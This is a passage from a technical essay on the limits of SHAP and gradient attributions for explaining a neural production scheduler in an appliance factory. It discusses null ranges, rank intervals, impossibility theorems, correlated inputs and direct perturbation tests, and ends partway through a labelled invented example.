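Some of the preprint's patterns were ambiguous rather than small. In the DeepSHAP plot for product 2, full stock of product 8 gets negative, zero and positive scores, and Fischer and colleagues say that this pattern cannot be interpreted. But when product 4's own stock gave an ambiguous pattern in week 42, they interpreted it as support for the setup rule.

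Scores of both signs can come from an interaction, where a feature's effect depends on another feature. For example, a toy network might give product 4 the score

$$f = (s - 0.5)(0.5 - c),$$

where $s$ is the stock of product 4, and $c$ is 1 if another product is critical and 0 if not. The background has half-full stock, and another product is critical in half of its states. At a stock of 0.9, the stock's Shapley value is +0.1 if no other product is critical and −0.1 if one is. In a summary plot these are two red dots on opposite sides of zero, although the network follows a perfectly clear rule. If the two situations are equally common, the stock's average score is 0.

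The background sample can also cause the ambiguity. For the same decision, a score close to zero may be positive with one sample and negative with another. Another possible cause is that the features depend on each other, so that DeepSHAP evaluates impossible states. In the appliance line, net demand already subtracts the stock, and the fill level of the whole buffer depends on all eight stocks. If DeepSHAP replaces product 8's stock with a reference value but keeps its net demand and the fill level, the three values may no longer describe a possible state of the buffer.

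An analyst can tell these causes apart by repeating the calculation:

- Split the decisions by a second feature, such as the highest criticality among the other products. If the signs separate, there is an interaction.
- Keep the decision and draw a new background sample. If the sign changes, the first sample was too small to determine it.
- Use only background states that resemble the actual state in the features that depend on each other. If the pattern disappears, it probably came from impossible states.

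More than one of these can be true at once. Scores of opposite sign cancel in an average, so the analyst should also report the share of positive scores.

### Few decisions for a product

Fischer and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP works better for products with many cases, such as product 5, than for those with few, such as product 7. Having few cases would be a concern if they were training a model on the 103 decisions, but the scheduler was already trained. An analyst can calculate scores for all eight products at each decision, so product 7 has as many scores as product 5. However, the run lacks decisions at which product 7 was a serious candidate.

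The scheduler made at most 11 lots of product 7, in a single stretch. If the 11 decisions were independent, a rule that holds in only 76% of such states would still match the scores at all 11 about 5% of the time. Successive decisions in one stretch are far from independent, so 11 matches would be even weaker evidence for the rule than that 5% suggests.

More recorded weeks would help only if they included close decisions about product 7. The analyst can find such decisions by simulating many weeks and keeping the states in which product 7's probability is between, say, 0.1 and 0.9. The analyst should then state that the results describe only how the scheduler treats close decisions.

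### Finding the null range

Even on a suitable scale, a score must be compared with the null range, which is the set of attribution values that appear when the hypothesised effect is known to be absent. A score of 0.08 means little if a useless feature often scores 0.1.

An analyst can measure what scores a useless feature gets by adding one to the scheduler's inputs. The simulator supplies a 34th number that looks like a stock level but has nothing to do with the factory, and the developers retrain the scheduler. They have to retrain it because a feature added to the finished network with a weight of zero would always score exactly 0. Retraining is practical on this line. With lots of 50, the successful runs of Müller and colleagues needed about 800,000 simulated decisions on average. To get a null range for the last-product flags, the developers need to add a useless flag that is on about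 as often as the real ones, because a continuous feature may behave differently.

Shuffling inputs takes less work, but it is easy to misuse. If the analyst swaps the stocks of product 8 between decisions and explains the same network again, low stock will still get positive scores because the network responds to stock. Shuffling breaks the link between the stock and the rest of the state, but it can remove the network's reliance on the stock only if it is done during training.

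But shuffling does suit a rule about *when* a score should be positive. For example, the combined rules predict a higher score for a product's flag when no other product is critical. The analyst can measure the difference in score between the two groups of decisions, then shuffle the labels "critical" and "not critical" a thousand times and recalculate the difference each time to get the null range. If the decisions come from a recorded run, the labels for whole stretches of decisions should move together, because neighbouring states are similar.

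The classic check is to replace a trained model's weights with random ones and see whether the attributions change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) did this to image classifiers, layer by layer from the output downwards. For some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, the attributions hardly changed, so they could not have depended much on what the network had learned. Input x Gradient had a related problem, because multiplying by the input left the outlines of the image visible even when the weights were random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that attribution and several other methods can still produce plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks.

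For a scheduler, random weights give a misleading null range if the scores are for probabilities. An untrained network often gives all eight products probabilities near 1/8, where the slope factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.11. A trained network that is 99.9999% certain has a factor of 0.000001. The scores for its firmest rules would fall well inside the null range because the untrained network is less certain. The analyst should compare scores for the log-odds instead, and shuffle the trained weights within each layer rather than draw new ones, which keeps their sizes the same.

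Random weights remove everything the network has learned, which is more than a test of the setup rule requires. The best comparison may be the scheduler's own network from an earlier stage of training. Müller and colleagues describe three stages, and the weight on setup effort in the reward was 0 in the first two. The scheduler moved on from each of these once its total idle time averaged less than 100 seconds over the last 100 simulated runs. By the end of the second stage, it had therefore learned to avoid idle time without ever being penalized for a setup. If the developers saved that network, its flag scores would show how large such scores get without a setup penalty. They need not be zero, because the last product also carries information about stocks. Clearly higher flag scores from the finished scheduler in the same states would support the setup rule.

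If a feature has no effect, its score in the real network still has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding its scores in all 19 null networks, provided that the 20 networks are otherwise alike. With 33 features, one or two would pass this test by luck. An analyst who tests all the features should therefore compare the real scores with the largest score from each null network.

### Intervals for scores and ranks

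Fischer and colleagues did not calculate intervals. They say that Input x Gradient gives the same values for the same data and network, and that confidence intervals may be necessary if someone retrains the network. But a repeatable calculation can still give a poor estimate of the scheduler's behaviour in other weeks. They do suggest intervals in their recommended workflow, and cite Interval FastSHAP (Napolitano and colleagues, 2023) as one way to get them.

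An interval has to match the question:

- To find out whether the DeepSHAP score depends on the background sample, the analyst keeps the network and the decision and draws many samples, as Yuan and colleagues did.
- To find out whether the pattern holds in other weeks, the analyst keeps the network and simulates new weeks. Each week should count as one observation, whatever number of decisions it contains.
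- To find out whether training reliably produces the pattern, the developers train several schedulers that differ only in the random seed, the number that starts the random draws.

Schedulers trained from different seeds can differ a lot. With lots of 20, all ten runs of Müller and colleagues produced plans without idle time, but the setup effort of these plans ranged from 147 to 239. With lots of 50, it ranged only from 219 to 238. But a factory uses only one of these schedulers, and an interval over seeds doesn't describe that one. Even if the setup rule appears in nine of ten networks, it may be missing from the one in use.

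Ranks need intervals too. In product 1's list, the eighth and ninth features score 0.01385 and 0.01369, so a few other decisions could easily reverse their order. Neuhof and Benjamini deal with this problem in *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024. They treat the observed ranking as an estimate of a true one and calculate an interval $[L_j, U_j]$ for the true rank of each feature $j$. The intervals have simultaneous coverage, which means that

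$$P\bigl(\text{every true rank lies in its interval}\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

Separate 95% intervals would not be enough for an analyst who picks the top features after seeing the ranking. If the errors were independent, 33 separate intervals would all be correct only about 18% of the time. Simultaneous intervals remain valid however the analyst picks the features, but they can be wide. If the interval for product 8's flag ran from rank 3 to rank 20, the analyst could not rule out that the flag belongs in the top ten, even if the estimated ranking left it out.

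### Too small to find, or too small to matter

A score inside the null range means the analyst has not detected an effect. To show that an effect is negligible, the analyst has to rule out every effect large enough to matter. The usual method is an equivalence test, which needs a margin chosen in advance.

The earlier version of the setup rule used a margin of 0.05 in the probability of making a product. The analyst estimates the average effect over many weeks and calculates a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level:

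| 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.08 to 0.14 | The effect is large enough to matter. |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter. |
| −0.02 to 0.04 | Any effect is too small to matter. |
| −0.08 to 0.10 | The data can't decide. |

The amount of data determines whether a small average effect can be called negligible. Suppose the effect averages 0.01 and varies between weeks with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 10 weeks, the interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.10, which is too wide to tell whether the average effect is negligible. With 100 weeks and the same average, it runs from about −0.015 to 0.035, so the average effect is negligible. The result of an ordinary significance test would be "no significant effect" in both cases.

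The test for the last-product flags needs the full change in probability, not an Input x Gradient score. DeepSHAP gives this change when the changed state is its only background. Large effects in opposite directions can average to a negligible value, so the analyst should also count the states in which the change is smaller than the margin.

The right margin depends on how the factory uses the scheduler. If the factory always takes the most likely product, a change of 0.01 in a probability matters only when two products are almost tied. Müller and colleagues instead sampled actions at random from each trained scheduler's probabilities to produce 20 plans and kept the best one, because this often gave a slightly better plan. With random draws, an extra probability of 0.01 at each of 103 decisions adds about one lot per plan. A margin of 0.05 would allow about five extra lots, which planners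 might well consider too many.

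## What attributions cannot establish about the model's behaviour

A score can be large, stable and well outside the null range and still mislead an analyst about what the scheduler would do if the feature changed. Fischer and colleagues follow the usual reading of Input x Gradient, in which a positive score means that the feature makes an action more likely and a negative score means that it makes the action less likely. Analysts often read SHAP scores in a similar way and conclude that increasing a feature with a positive score would raise the output further. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can guarantee this conclusion in general.

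### Guessing behaviour from a score

They treat the question as a hypothesis test. Suppose a planner wants to know whether the scheduler becomes less likely to make product 8 when that product's stock rises a little and every other input stays the same. The null hypothesis is that the scheduler becomes less likely to make it, and the alternative is that it becomes more likely. The analyst sees only the attributions at one state and has to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

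Write $\mathcal{F}^{(0)}$ for the set of networks that satisfy the null hypothesis, $\mathcal{F}^{(1)}$ for those that satisfy the alternative, and $\Phi(f)$ for the attributions of a network $f$. The analyst's decision rule $h$ turns attributions into a probability of rejecting, which can lie between 0 and 1 because the analyst may toss a coin. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(0)}} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f)).$$

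Specificity is the chance of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true. The symbol inf means that each is taken for the least favourable network in its set. An analyst who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, so the two add up to 1. Theorem 3.3 states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

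$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary within an interval around its current value, and some of the background lies outside that interval. Second, for any behaviour the analyst is asking about inside the interval, the class of possible networks contains one that behaves that way there and continues in straight lines outside it. Moderately large networks with the common ReLU activation function (which outputs 0 for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise) meet the second assumption.

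### Two schedulers with the same score

A small table illustrates the idea of the proof with the probability of making product 8 under two schedulers that depend only on that product's stock. Each probability varies linearly between the listed points.

| Stock of product 8 | Scheduler A | Scheduler B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 (current state) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

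Near the current state, A follows the planner's rule and B does the opposite. But completeness requires the stock's score to equal the output at the current state minus the output at the background, which is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 for both. An analyst who sees only this score must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability, $\tau$, for A and B. Specificity therefore can't exceed $1-\tau$, and sensitivity can't exceed $\tau$.

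Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works for any two local behaviours and any value of the attribution, because one can always adjust the output far from the current state to produce the desired score. The score can also change when the behaviour near the current state does not. If scheduler A had an output of 0.9 at a stock of 0.5, its score would change from +0.4 to −0.3.

A score of zero also does not establish that the model ignores a feature, because the theorem allows the model to respond strongly to it anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of Liu and colleagues, who studied the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

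### How often the sign misleads

A theorem about the least favourable network needs only one awkward pair like A and B, and trained networks might rarely be that awkward. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at an average over very simple models with one input,

$$f(x) = a x^n - x,$$

where $n$ is fixed at 2 or more and $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. Their Proposition 3.10 covers backgrounds in which the average of $X^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, and puts the chance that the two signs differ between 25% and 50%.

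For example, let $n = 2$ and let half the background values be 0.866 and the other half −0.866. The average of $X$ is then 0 and the average of $X^2$ is 0.75. By completeness, the attribution is $0.25a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. The two have different signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. With $a = 2$, the slope is +3 and the attribution is −0.5.

The range of 25% to 50% depends on the background having an average near zero, which the proposition does not state. If every background value is 0.9, the stated condition holds for $n = 2$ (the average of $X^2$ is 0.81), but the signs differ only when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 0.53, less than 1% of the time. The proposition therefore does not give a general error rate for SHAP. The sign of the score is a much better guide to the slope when the background is close to the state, because the score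 then measures the change over only a short step.

### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested the methods on real data, using five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and calculated attributions for 20 test examples per network.

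To find the true behaviour, they made 20 copies of each example, moving one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. They then tested the attributions on two tasks. The analyst has to tell whether raising the feature gives a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the feature is among the 20% of features that move the output most. For each task, they tried 40 cut-offs for the score and plotted false alarms against correct detections.

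SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks were simple enough for a local slope to describe them over a wider range.

The first task was a harder test of SHAP than a careful analyst would apply, because it used only the score, with the same cut-off for every example, and ignored whether the feature was above or below its background average. In a linear model, the sign of a SHAP score matches the sign of the weight only when the feature is above its average, so a test on the score alone would do little better than chance even there. An analyst can get the missing comparison from the colours in a summary plot. The same problem may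 explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's lowest value as its reference than with the average. Every value is at or above the lowest one, so in a linear model the sign would always be right.

The second task used only the size of the score, so the sign could not have hurt SHAP's results. But size can also mislead, because a feature near its average gets a small score even if its weight is large. The experiments are good evidence against reading direction or sensitivity directly from a single SHAP score, but weaker evidence against reading them from a whole plot.

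### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the attributions at a single state, while the appliance study covered patterns over 103 decisions. Additional states can make it much easier to tell schedulers apart. If the run also had decisions at stocks of 0.1 and 0.3, scheduler A's scores would be +0.5, +0.4 and +0.3 in order of rising stock, and B's would be +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5. A summary plot would show the difference. With only one feature, a SHAP score is the output minus a constant, so a plot of enough scores traces the shape of the network's output curve.

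Even 103 decisions leave gaps between the states they cover. The Shapley values for a finite run and background depend on the outputs at a finite number of states, and two networks can agree at all of those states while having opposite slopes in between. An analyst who infers a slope from the pattern is therefore assuming that the output doesn't swing up and down between neighbouring states. This is a reasonable assumption for a trained scheduler, but the attributions don't establish it. With 33 features, the inference is harder still because neighbouring dots in one row of a summary plot can come from states that differ in all the other features.

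DeepSHAP only approximates SHAP, and its scores depend on the network's internal steps, so it isn't linear in the exact sense the theorem requires. This does little to prevent the same problem. In a network where only the stock is connected to the output, every other feature scores 0, so by completeness the stock's score is the entire difference, as it is for schedulers A and B.

Input x Gradient is not complete in general, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can perfectly separate models that hardly respond to a feature from models that clearly do, provided that the change in the feature is small enough. Dividing an Input x Gradient score by the feature's value recovers that gradient, unless the value is 0. The division has to be done at each decision, because an average of the products over a run doesn't determine the average slope.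 A gradient might be adequate for the effect of one lot on a stock figure, which for product 8 rose from 0.174 to 0.200 in the published example, but a last-product flag changes from 0 to 1, which may be too large a change.

The flags also fall outside the theorem, which needs a feature that can take more than a few values. If a flag were the only input, its score against a background with the flag at its other value would be exactly the effect of switching it. The theorem is therefore a bigger threat to the criticality rule, which is about stocks and demands, than to the setup rule. (The flags have a separate problem, which comes from the way they depend on each other.)

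Linear models are also an exception, because dividing a feature's attribution by its difference from the background average gives the feature's weight. If a logit has a weight of −2 on stock, a stock of 0.2 against a background average of 0.5 has an attribution of +0.6, and dividing by the difference of −0.3 gives −2. A network that is nearly linear in the relevant range should behave similarly. The appliance scheduler is unlikely to be nearly linear over its whole range if it has learned criticality, which is a ratio. Even assuming only that the output moves in one direction as stock rises would exclude most of the ways the criticality rule could fail.

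Some SHAP scores look wrong because they correctly measure something other than what the reader wants to know. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the score for $x$ is +2. This correctly explains why the output is above average, but someone who increased $x$ to raise the output further would lower it, because the output peaks at $x = 1$.

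The size of a score can mislead in the same way. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, they all get the same score. With values of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature scores 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other. Criticality also multiplies net demand by the inverse of how long the stock will last. The scheduler's inputs don't average zero, so the two scores may differ, but their relative sizes still wouldn't show which quantity was unusual.

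### Flags that cannot change alone

At every decision after the first, exactly one of the eight last-product flags is on. A flag's score describes the effect of changing that flag alone, but in the factory a flag can't change without another changing too. As a result, the same flag can get opposite scores in two networks that make identical choices in every possible state.

Suppose the flags contribute to the logit of product 8 as a weighted sum, and the two networks are otherwise identical. In DeepSHAP's reference state, product 5 was made last, while in the state to be explained, product 8 was made last.

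| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of product 8's flag | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight of every other flag | 0 | −1 |
| Constant | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution if product 8 was last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution if another product was last | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSHAP score of product 8's flag | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepSHAP score of product 5's flag | 0 | +1 |
| Input x Gradient score of product 8's flag | +0.5 | −0.5 |

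Both networks favour repeating product 8 by the same 0.5. They differ only when no flag or more than one flag is on, which doesn't happen after the first decision. Recorded decisions can't distinguish the networks, and training provides almost no evidence for one over the other. The resulting weights therefore depend largely on the random starting weights and the details of the training algorithm.

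This weakens the evidence for the setup rule. In the Input x Gradient lists, the flags of products 1 and 5 have positive scores for making those products again. A network with the same behaviour but a different constant could have given them negative scores. The scheduler's behaviour does fix the *difference* between two flags' weights, which is 0.5 in both columns. The DeepSHAP scores of the two flags also add up to +0.5 in both, because the sum compares two states that can occur. An analyst can avoid the problem by treating all eight flags as a single feature with eight possible values.

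### Stock and demand that contradict each other

A product's net demand also depends on its stock, which is already subtracted from it. The net demand for the next 24 hours therefore has to be zero if the stock will last longer than that, and positive if the stock will run out sooner.

The preprint has figures for product 5 on both sides of this line. At one decision its net demand was 0.268 and its stock figure 0.302, and at another they were 0 and 0.522. Take the first as the state to explain and the second as the reference. The Shapley value needs two mixtures of them:

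| State | Net demand, next 24 h | Stock figure | Possible? | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.522 | yes | 0 |
| Demand replaced | 0.268 | 0.522 | no | 0.513 |
| Stock replaced | 0 | 0.302 | no | 0 |
| State to explain | 0.268 | 0.302 | yes | 0.887 |

In the second row, product 5 has enough stock for the day but also a shortage that day. In the third row, its stock will run out during the day, but nothing is missing. A network that calculated criticality exactly would give demand a score of +0.700 and stock a score of +0.187.

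That split depends entirely on the two impossible rows. Suppose another network has the same outputs in the first and last rows, but outputs 0.887 in the second and 0 in the third. It makes the same choices in the factory, but its attributions are 0.887 for demand and 0 for stock. The training data included neither impossible row, so the network's outputs there are an incidental result of how it generalises from the data it was trained on.

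DeepSHAP runs the network only on complete states, but the Shapley values it approximates are averages over these mixtures. The way it splits the output among features also depends on internal weights, which the network's behaviour on possible states doesn't fully determine either. The problem can affect dots that look normal as well as the stray dots that Fischer and colleagues noticed in their plots.

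Someone could exploit the mixtures on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally on real cases but behave differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP, another version of SHAP, creates. The explanations then made the models look fair. Nobody has a motive to do this with the appliance scheduler, but their result shows how much a score can depend on inputs that the model never receives in use.

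### Credit for a feature the network never uses

Filling in missing features only with values that fit the known ones avoids impossible states. The calculation then uses the $v(S)$ that Lundberg and Lee started from, a conditional average over realistic states that share the known features. However, this method can credit a feature that the network ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Merrick and Taly (2019) and Janzing and colleagues (2020) for showing that such a feature can get a large score.

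A scheduler might use only net demand, with an output of 1 when there is a shortage and 0 otherwise. If half of its states combine a shortage with low stock and the other half combine no shortage with high stock, its average output is 0.5. At a state with a shortage, knowing either the demand or the stock raises the conditional average to 1, because low stock occurs only with a shortage. The two features therefore share the credit equally, with +0.25 each, although changing the stock figure would never change the output. Independent replacement gives +0.5 to demand and 0 to stock, which correctly reflects what the network uses.

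Researchers disagree about whether shared credit is a mistake. Kumar and colleagues contrast Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical, with Adler and colleagues, who want to detect indirect influence. If a lender's model uses a postcode that stands in for race, an auditor may well want race to get some credit. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional scores and independent replacement a catch-22. For the scheduler, conditional scores suit an analyst who wants to know which numbers help to predict its choices. Finding out which numbers the network uses requires independent replacement, which creates impossible states.

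Conditional scores also depend on how many input features the designers use. Suppose demand adds nothing to the output by itself but adds 0.6 once the stock is known. Its score is 0.3. If the designers add an exact copy of the stock figure to the inputs, demand's score rises to 0.4, even if the network's outputs stay the same. The appliance scheduler has a redundant input too, because any one of the last-product flags can be worked out from the other seven.

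Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values as a repair in 2019. These average only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. An analyst of the appliance line could require a product's stock to come before its net demand, because stock helps determine net demand. A fully redundant feature that comes after its cause then gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores now depend heavily on how much the analyst knows or assumes about the causes. This is less of a worry than usual on the appliance line, because the designers calculate the features themselves and know exactly how one follows from another.

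### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

A separate criticism applies even when all inputs are independent. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (both Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compare Shapley values with logic-based explanations, which are the smallest sets of features that guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

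We can picture one of their examples, which has four yes-or-no inputs, as a warning light. The light is on when the power is on and exactly one of three valves is closed. At the moment the power is on and all three valves are open, so the light is off.

The three open valves guarantee this by themselves, and with any of them left out there is no guarantee, because closing that valve would switch the light on. So the valves are relevant and the power is irrelevant. To get the power's Shapley value, assume that all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely and calculate how often the light is on, given what is known so far:

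| Valves known to be open | Power not yet known | Power known to be on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random ordering, the power is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three valves, so its score is the average of the last column, about +0.17. The scores must add up to 0 − 0.1875, which leaves about −0.12 for each valve. The power is irrelevant, yet it gets the largest score, which is positive even though the light is off.

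Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with this defect exist for every number of inputs from four up. They also prove that a relevant feature can score exactly zero. Their lower bounds on the number of functions with such defects are a tiny share of all possible functions once there are more than a few inputs, so the proofs don't establish how common the problem is in practice. They disclose that NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2023 and recommend reading the public reviews.

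A defender of Shapley values can answer that the two approaches measure different things. The power makes a difference to the light in other states, and the score correctly reflects that having the power on makes the light more likely on average. Shapley values guarantee a score of zero only for a feature that makes no difference in any state. However, Huang and Marques-Silva quote other researchers who had promised that a feature with no influence *on the prediction* would score zero, and many users would take "the prediction" to mean the particular one being explained. The criticism is therefore right about a common reading of the scores, but "refutation" is too strong a word for what it shows about the scores themselves.

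When the appliance scheduler decides to make product 5, the stock of product 6 may have a high score even if the scheduler would have chosen product 5 whatever that stock had been. A planner could easily misread the score as showing that the stock was a reason for the decision.

One repair to the definition keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output $v(S)$ with 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, only sets containing all three valves have value 1, so each valve scores 1/3 and the power scores 0. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest a different measure, which ranks features by how often they appear in the minimal sets that guarantee the output, with more weight for smaller sets. This measure also gives the power a score of 0.

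Both repairs are hard to compute. The number of guaranteeing sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that any corrected Shapley value would probably be hard to compute, even for a class of logic circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute, because computing it would require deciding which features are relevant, which is itself hard. For a neural network with 25 continuous inputs and eight flags, a guarantee over all values may also be too strict. It would have to hold even in states with two flags on, unless the analyst builds the factory's constraints into the definition.

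SHAP software may also fail to reproduce the exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the software's ranking of features with the ranking from exact Shapley values on six small datasets with yes-or-no inputs. The software ordered every pair of features correctly in only 113 of 3,200 cases (3.5%), and it got eight pairs or fewer wrong in about 70% of cases. The study did not test neural networks, so these figures don't carry over to DeepSHAP, but an analyst could run the same comparison on a toy scheduler.

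### From the network's inputs to the factory

All these scores describe a calculation that starts with 33 numbers. Fischer and colleagues go further when an attribution matches a hypothesis. In their example, they give low stock in the buffer as the reason the scheduler decided to fill it, and they describe the result as an interpretation that involves causality. They also call their methods mainly correlative, which partly understates what the methods can show. Replacing an input independently and comparing the outputs is a kind of experiment on the network, so it can reveal causes inside the network's calculation, but not in the factory.

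One physical change alters several of the scheduler's inputs. For example, another lot of product 8 makes its stock last longer and raises the fill level of the buffer. It can also lower both of the product's net demands and may change two of the flags. The lot affects the next decision through all these changes together, but the attribution score for the stock figure covers only one of them and could have the opposite sign from the total effect.

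A low score for stock therefore doesn't mean that the scheduler ignores shortages. It might detect them entirely from net demand, and a planner would then see it respond to every shortage even though the stock figure had no effect on the output. A high score for stock shows at most that the network responds to the *recorded* stock. If the inventory system has the wrong number, the scheduler will respond to that number, and its attributions will look as sensible as they would if the number were right.

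Attributions also explain only the model's output, not its effect on production. If low stock of product 8 has a high score for the decision to make product 8, that does not show whether the new lot kept a final-assembly station running. The scores would be the same even if a later lot would have arrived in time.

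## Testing a rule by changing the scheduler's inputs

A planner who wants to know what the scheduler does when stock runs low can test it directly by lowering the stock in a simulated state and recording how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the question is precise, running the model repeatedly can work better than many attribution methods. For example, a single attribution could not distinguish schedulers A and B, which respond to stock in opposite ways, but running each at stocks of 0.1 and 0.3 is enough to tell them apart.

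A direct test needs only the scheduler's outputs, so the analyst can run it on the original network instead of a copy like the one Fischer and colleagues had to explain.

### Changing one quantity at a time

The analyst starts from a state the factory could reach, usually one from a simulated week, and runs the scheduler on it. The analyst then changes one quantity in the factory, recalculates every feature that depends on it, and runs the scheduler again.

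One quantity can affect several features. Suppose final assembly uses 10 units of product 8 an hour, day and night, for the remaining 120 hours of the planning period. The buffer has room for 1,000 units and holds 800, of which 100 are product 8. Adding one lot of 50 changes four features:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Net demand for product 8, next 24 h | 140 | 90 |
| Net demand for product 8, rest of the period | 1,100 | 1,050 |
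| Time the stock of product 8 will last | 10 h | 15 h |
| Fill level of the whole buffer | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Criticality falls from 14 to 6. If the analyst changed only the time the stock will last, criticality would be 9.3, but that state can't occur. The safest method is to edit the stock in the simulator and let its code recalculate the features.

If the buffer is full, the analyst has to remove 50 units of another product to make room, and the test then measures the effect of exchanging stock between two products. The extra lot might also cover all the remaining demand for product 8. A mask like the one in the batch-size study would then rule out product 8 regardless of what the network had learned about stock, so the analyst should also record the logits before masking.

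To change the last product, the analyst switches its flag off and another product's flag on. The stocks can usually stay as they are, because different production orders can lead to the same stocks. With eight possible last products, seven more runs cover every alternative at that state.

The analyst should record both the change in log-odds and any change in the chosen product, because an input can affect the log-odds without changing the choice. In the toy scheduler with products 5 and 8, setting the flag for having just made product 5 raises that product's log-odds from −1.1 to −0.6, but product 8 remains the more likely choice.

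Direct tests can also check Fischer and colleagues' assumption that the network has learned to combine demand and stock into criticality. If final assembly used 20 units of product 8 an hour and the buffer held 282, criticality would again be about 14. A scheduler that relied only on criticality would give the same log-odds in both states. If the network's log-odds differed clearly across many such pairs, it would have to be using more than criticality.

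### How many evaluations are enough

A feature such as stock can take many values, and the scheduler might respond to only some of them. The analyst wants to know whether raising a feature by up to $\delta$ ever raises the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. Theorem 5.1 by Bilodeau and colleagues gives the number of evaluations needed to find such an increase. The theorem assumes the model is $L$-Lipschitz, so its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the feature.

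The test tries $n$ random values in the range and reports an effect if any of them raises the output. If no value in the range raises the output, the test never reports an effect, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity is

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

Take $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If the output is up by 0.01 at some value of the feature, it can't fall back to its starting level within a distance of 0.01 on either side. A random value in that stretch, which is 0.02 wide and covers 40% of the range, would reveal the effect. Five random values all miss it with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$, so the sensitivity is about 92%.

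The formula overestimates the chance of detection when the output rises only at the far end of the range, because half of the stretch then lies outside the range. With five random values, the chance of detecting such an effect is only 67%. Evenly spaced values work better. Under the same assumptions, testing three values, one in the middle of each third of the range, would always detect it.

For $p$ features that change together, $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ becomes $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^p$. With ten features, about one random draw in 9,500 finds the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity of over 90%, though their formula gives 88% at 20,000 and reaches 90% at about 22,000. The problem at the edge of the range is also much worse. If the output rises only when all ten features are near their upper limits, 20,000 random draws would find the effect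 about 0.2% of the time. A grid with three values per feature would always find it, using 59,049 evaluations.

These numbers are large because the effect may appear only for one combination of the ten features. Changing the features one at a time, with five values each, takes 50 evaluations but can miss that combination. For the appliance scheduler's 25 continuous inputs, the formula requires about 20 billion evaluations to reach 90% for a single setting of the flags.

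The analyst also needs a value for $L$, and 1 may be far too low. In the published switch to product 8, the slope of criticality with respect to the stock figure is about −6.3. With $L = 6.3$, the formula gives a sensitivity of only 28% for five evaluations.

### The setup rule in 60 invented states

The setup rule, as stated in advance, predicts that the scheduler's probability of choosing product 8 is at least 0.05 higher if the station has just made product 8 than if it has just made product 5. Suppose the planners require this in 90% of states, rather than the originally planned 80%, and the analyst tests one state from each of 60 new simulated weeks. The results below are invented.

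| Effect of moving the flag from product 5 to product 8 | States |
|---|---|
| Product 8 becomes more probable by at least 0.05 | 57 |
| Product 8 becomes more probable by less than 0.05 | 2 |
| Product 8 becomes less probable | 1 |

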